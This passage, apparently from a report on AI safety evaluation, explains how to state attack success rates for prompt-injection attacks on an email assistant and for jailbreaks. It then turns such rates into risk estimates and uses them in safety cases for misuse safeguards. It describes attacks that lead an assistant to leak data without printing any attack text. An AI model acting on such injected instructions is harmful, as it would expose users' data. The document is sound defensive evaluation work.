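| Threat class | Instructions in an incoming email that try to leak data | Single-prompt jailbreaks for eleven kinds of harmful content |
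| Access | Can send emails and knows the defence, but cannot read the inbox | Can send text prompts only |
| Budget | 100 attempts for each goal by an adaptive program | One prompt per attempt, using known techniques |
| Success criterion | A program confirms that the assistant sent the data to the attacker | An automated judge finds that the answer violates a written standard |
| Rate | 6 of 120 goals, or 5% (95% interval about 2% to 11%) | 18.65% of answers |
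| Date | 1 December 2026 | 2026 |

The email assistant's developer should not shorten this claim to "95% secure". The claim does not cover an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts or one who has read the inbox, and it does not imply that 5% of users will lose data. Even if the attackers had reached none of the 120 goals, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 2.5%, and that bound would apply only to similar goals and the same attacking program.

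The success criterion needs to specify the judge as well as the harm, because changing the judge can reverse a comparison between models. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that researchers often took their criteria from earlier datasets or judges without stating them. The claim also needs a date, since it may no longer hold once a new attack appears.

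A sample of ordinary use supports a different claim: "In November 2026, reviewers checked a random sample of 3,000 requests from paying customers and found no message sent to the wrong person, so the rate for those customers that month was probably below 0.1%." The developer could publish both claims side by side, since combining them into one safety score would hide which one had changed.

### From a success rate to a risk

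Risk depends on how often people attack, how often they succeed, and how much harm each success causes. Suppose attackers try 1,000 times a year to make the email assistant pass on a phishing link, and succeed 20% of the time at an average cost of $50. Others try 100 times a year to redirect a payment, and succeed 2% of the time at an average cost of $200,000. The expected losses are $10,000 a year from phishing links and $400,000 a year from redirected payments, so the payment attack costs 40 times as much despite having a tenth of the success rate.

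Most benchmarks do not provide the information for such a calculation. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed use a pass-or-fail proportion as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels by citing research, industry standards or usage policies.

Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, using a public collection of chatbot conversations:

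| Category | Harmful requests refused | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The figures for violence and sexual content here are recalculated from the formula, because the published ones (about 11,500 and 1,200 per million) don't follow from it and put the two categories in the wrong order. The corrected figures still measure exposure rather than harm, and a single answer about self-harm could do more harm than thousands of answers with sexual content.

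Yu and colleagues also estimate what copyright infringement could cost a platform. In HarmBench, attacks got GPT-4 Turbo to reproduce copyrighted material 0.6% of the time. They assume a platform with 3.6 million queries a year, of which about 1% are relevant attacks. If 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action and average damages are $31,591, the expected cost is about $14,000 a year. They present this as a rough illustration. The figure is probably too high, because the 1% covers all queries that look like jailbreaks, not only those about copyright.

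Such calculations also treat the number of attacks as fixed, but attackers respond to rewards, so an attack that starts working may attract many more attempts. Doubling the success rate could therefore much more than double the harm.

Since a benchmark can miss attacks, Yu and colleagues suggest treating its failure rate as a lower bound and adding a safety margin, as engineers do when they build a bridge to carry more than its expected load. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that margins work for bridges because stress is measurable and a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will hold 50, while software usually has no such scale. An assistant that withstands 1,000 attempts by one program may fail the first time someone tries a different method. A margin seems reasonable for more attempts of the same kind, but it is little more than a guess for new kinds of attack.

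Severity is also hard to estimate because, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out, red-team exercises usually stop once the model produces harmful content. Testers rarely check whether a person could use the content, or what the same person could have done with a web search. A successful attack adds little danger if a search engine would have helped just as much.

### How safety cases use attack results

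A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. By a novice, they mean someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The argument turns attack results into an estimate of risk:

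1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent one route to the harm.
2. A red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil these requests. The developer records how many requests each person has fulfilled against the time they have spent getting past the safeguards.
3. The developer adds time for account bans, which a separate team tests, and extends the curves to longer periods.
4. A mathematical model combines this delay with estimates of how long novices would persist and how likely they would be to succeed. The added risk is the difference between the results with and without the assistant.
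5. The developer releases the assistant only if the risk is below a set threshold. Testing continues after release, and the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the estimate crosses the threshold.

This is close to what Littlewood and colleagues proposed in 1993, because the argument uses the attack result as a measure of effort. The same result can lead to different conclusions. If safeguards add 40 hours to a project that would take a novice 1,000, they will deter few people. But if the assistant would have saved the novice only 30 hours, the extra 40 hours make the assistant not worth using.

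The argument also depends on premises that the attack test cannot establish. The red team must be more competent on average than the novices, the requests must be representative, and the assistant must behave in the test as it does in deployment. The developer must also be able to correct a problem within about a month of noticing that the risk is rising. Several of the argument's inputs come from expert surveys. The argument also rests on the assumption that the assistant poses no relevant risk except by helping novices along one route. If an expert could also misuse the assistant, the developer would need a further argument.

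Clymer and colleagues follow the UK AI Security Institute's five-step principles for evaluating safeguards. The developer first specifies the attacker and the harm to prevent, then describes the safeguards. The third and fourth steps cover the evaluation, and in the last step the developer assembles the evidence into an argument. An attack success rate is therefore one of several inputs to that argument.

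According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), US guidance from NIST on dual-use models also recommends that evaluations imitate the expected conditions of use. The paper's framework applies this to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by giving each test a standard attacker profile and limits on resources. The paper also cites a review of developers' published reports on their models, none of which met a standard set of criteria for describing chemical and biological tests. Outsiders checking a safety case in this area would probably have to ask the developer for the missing details.
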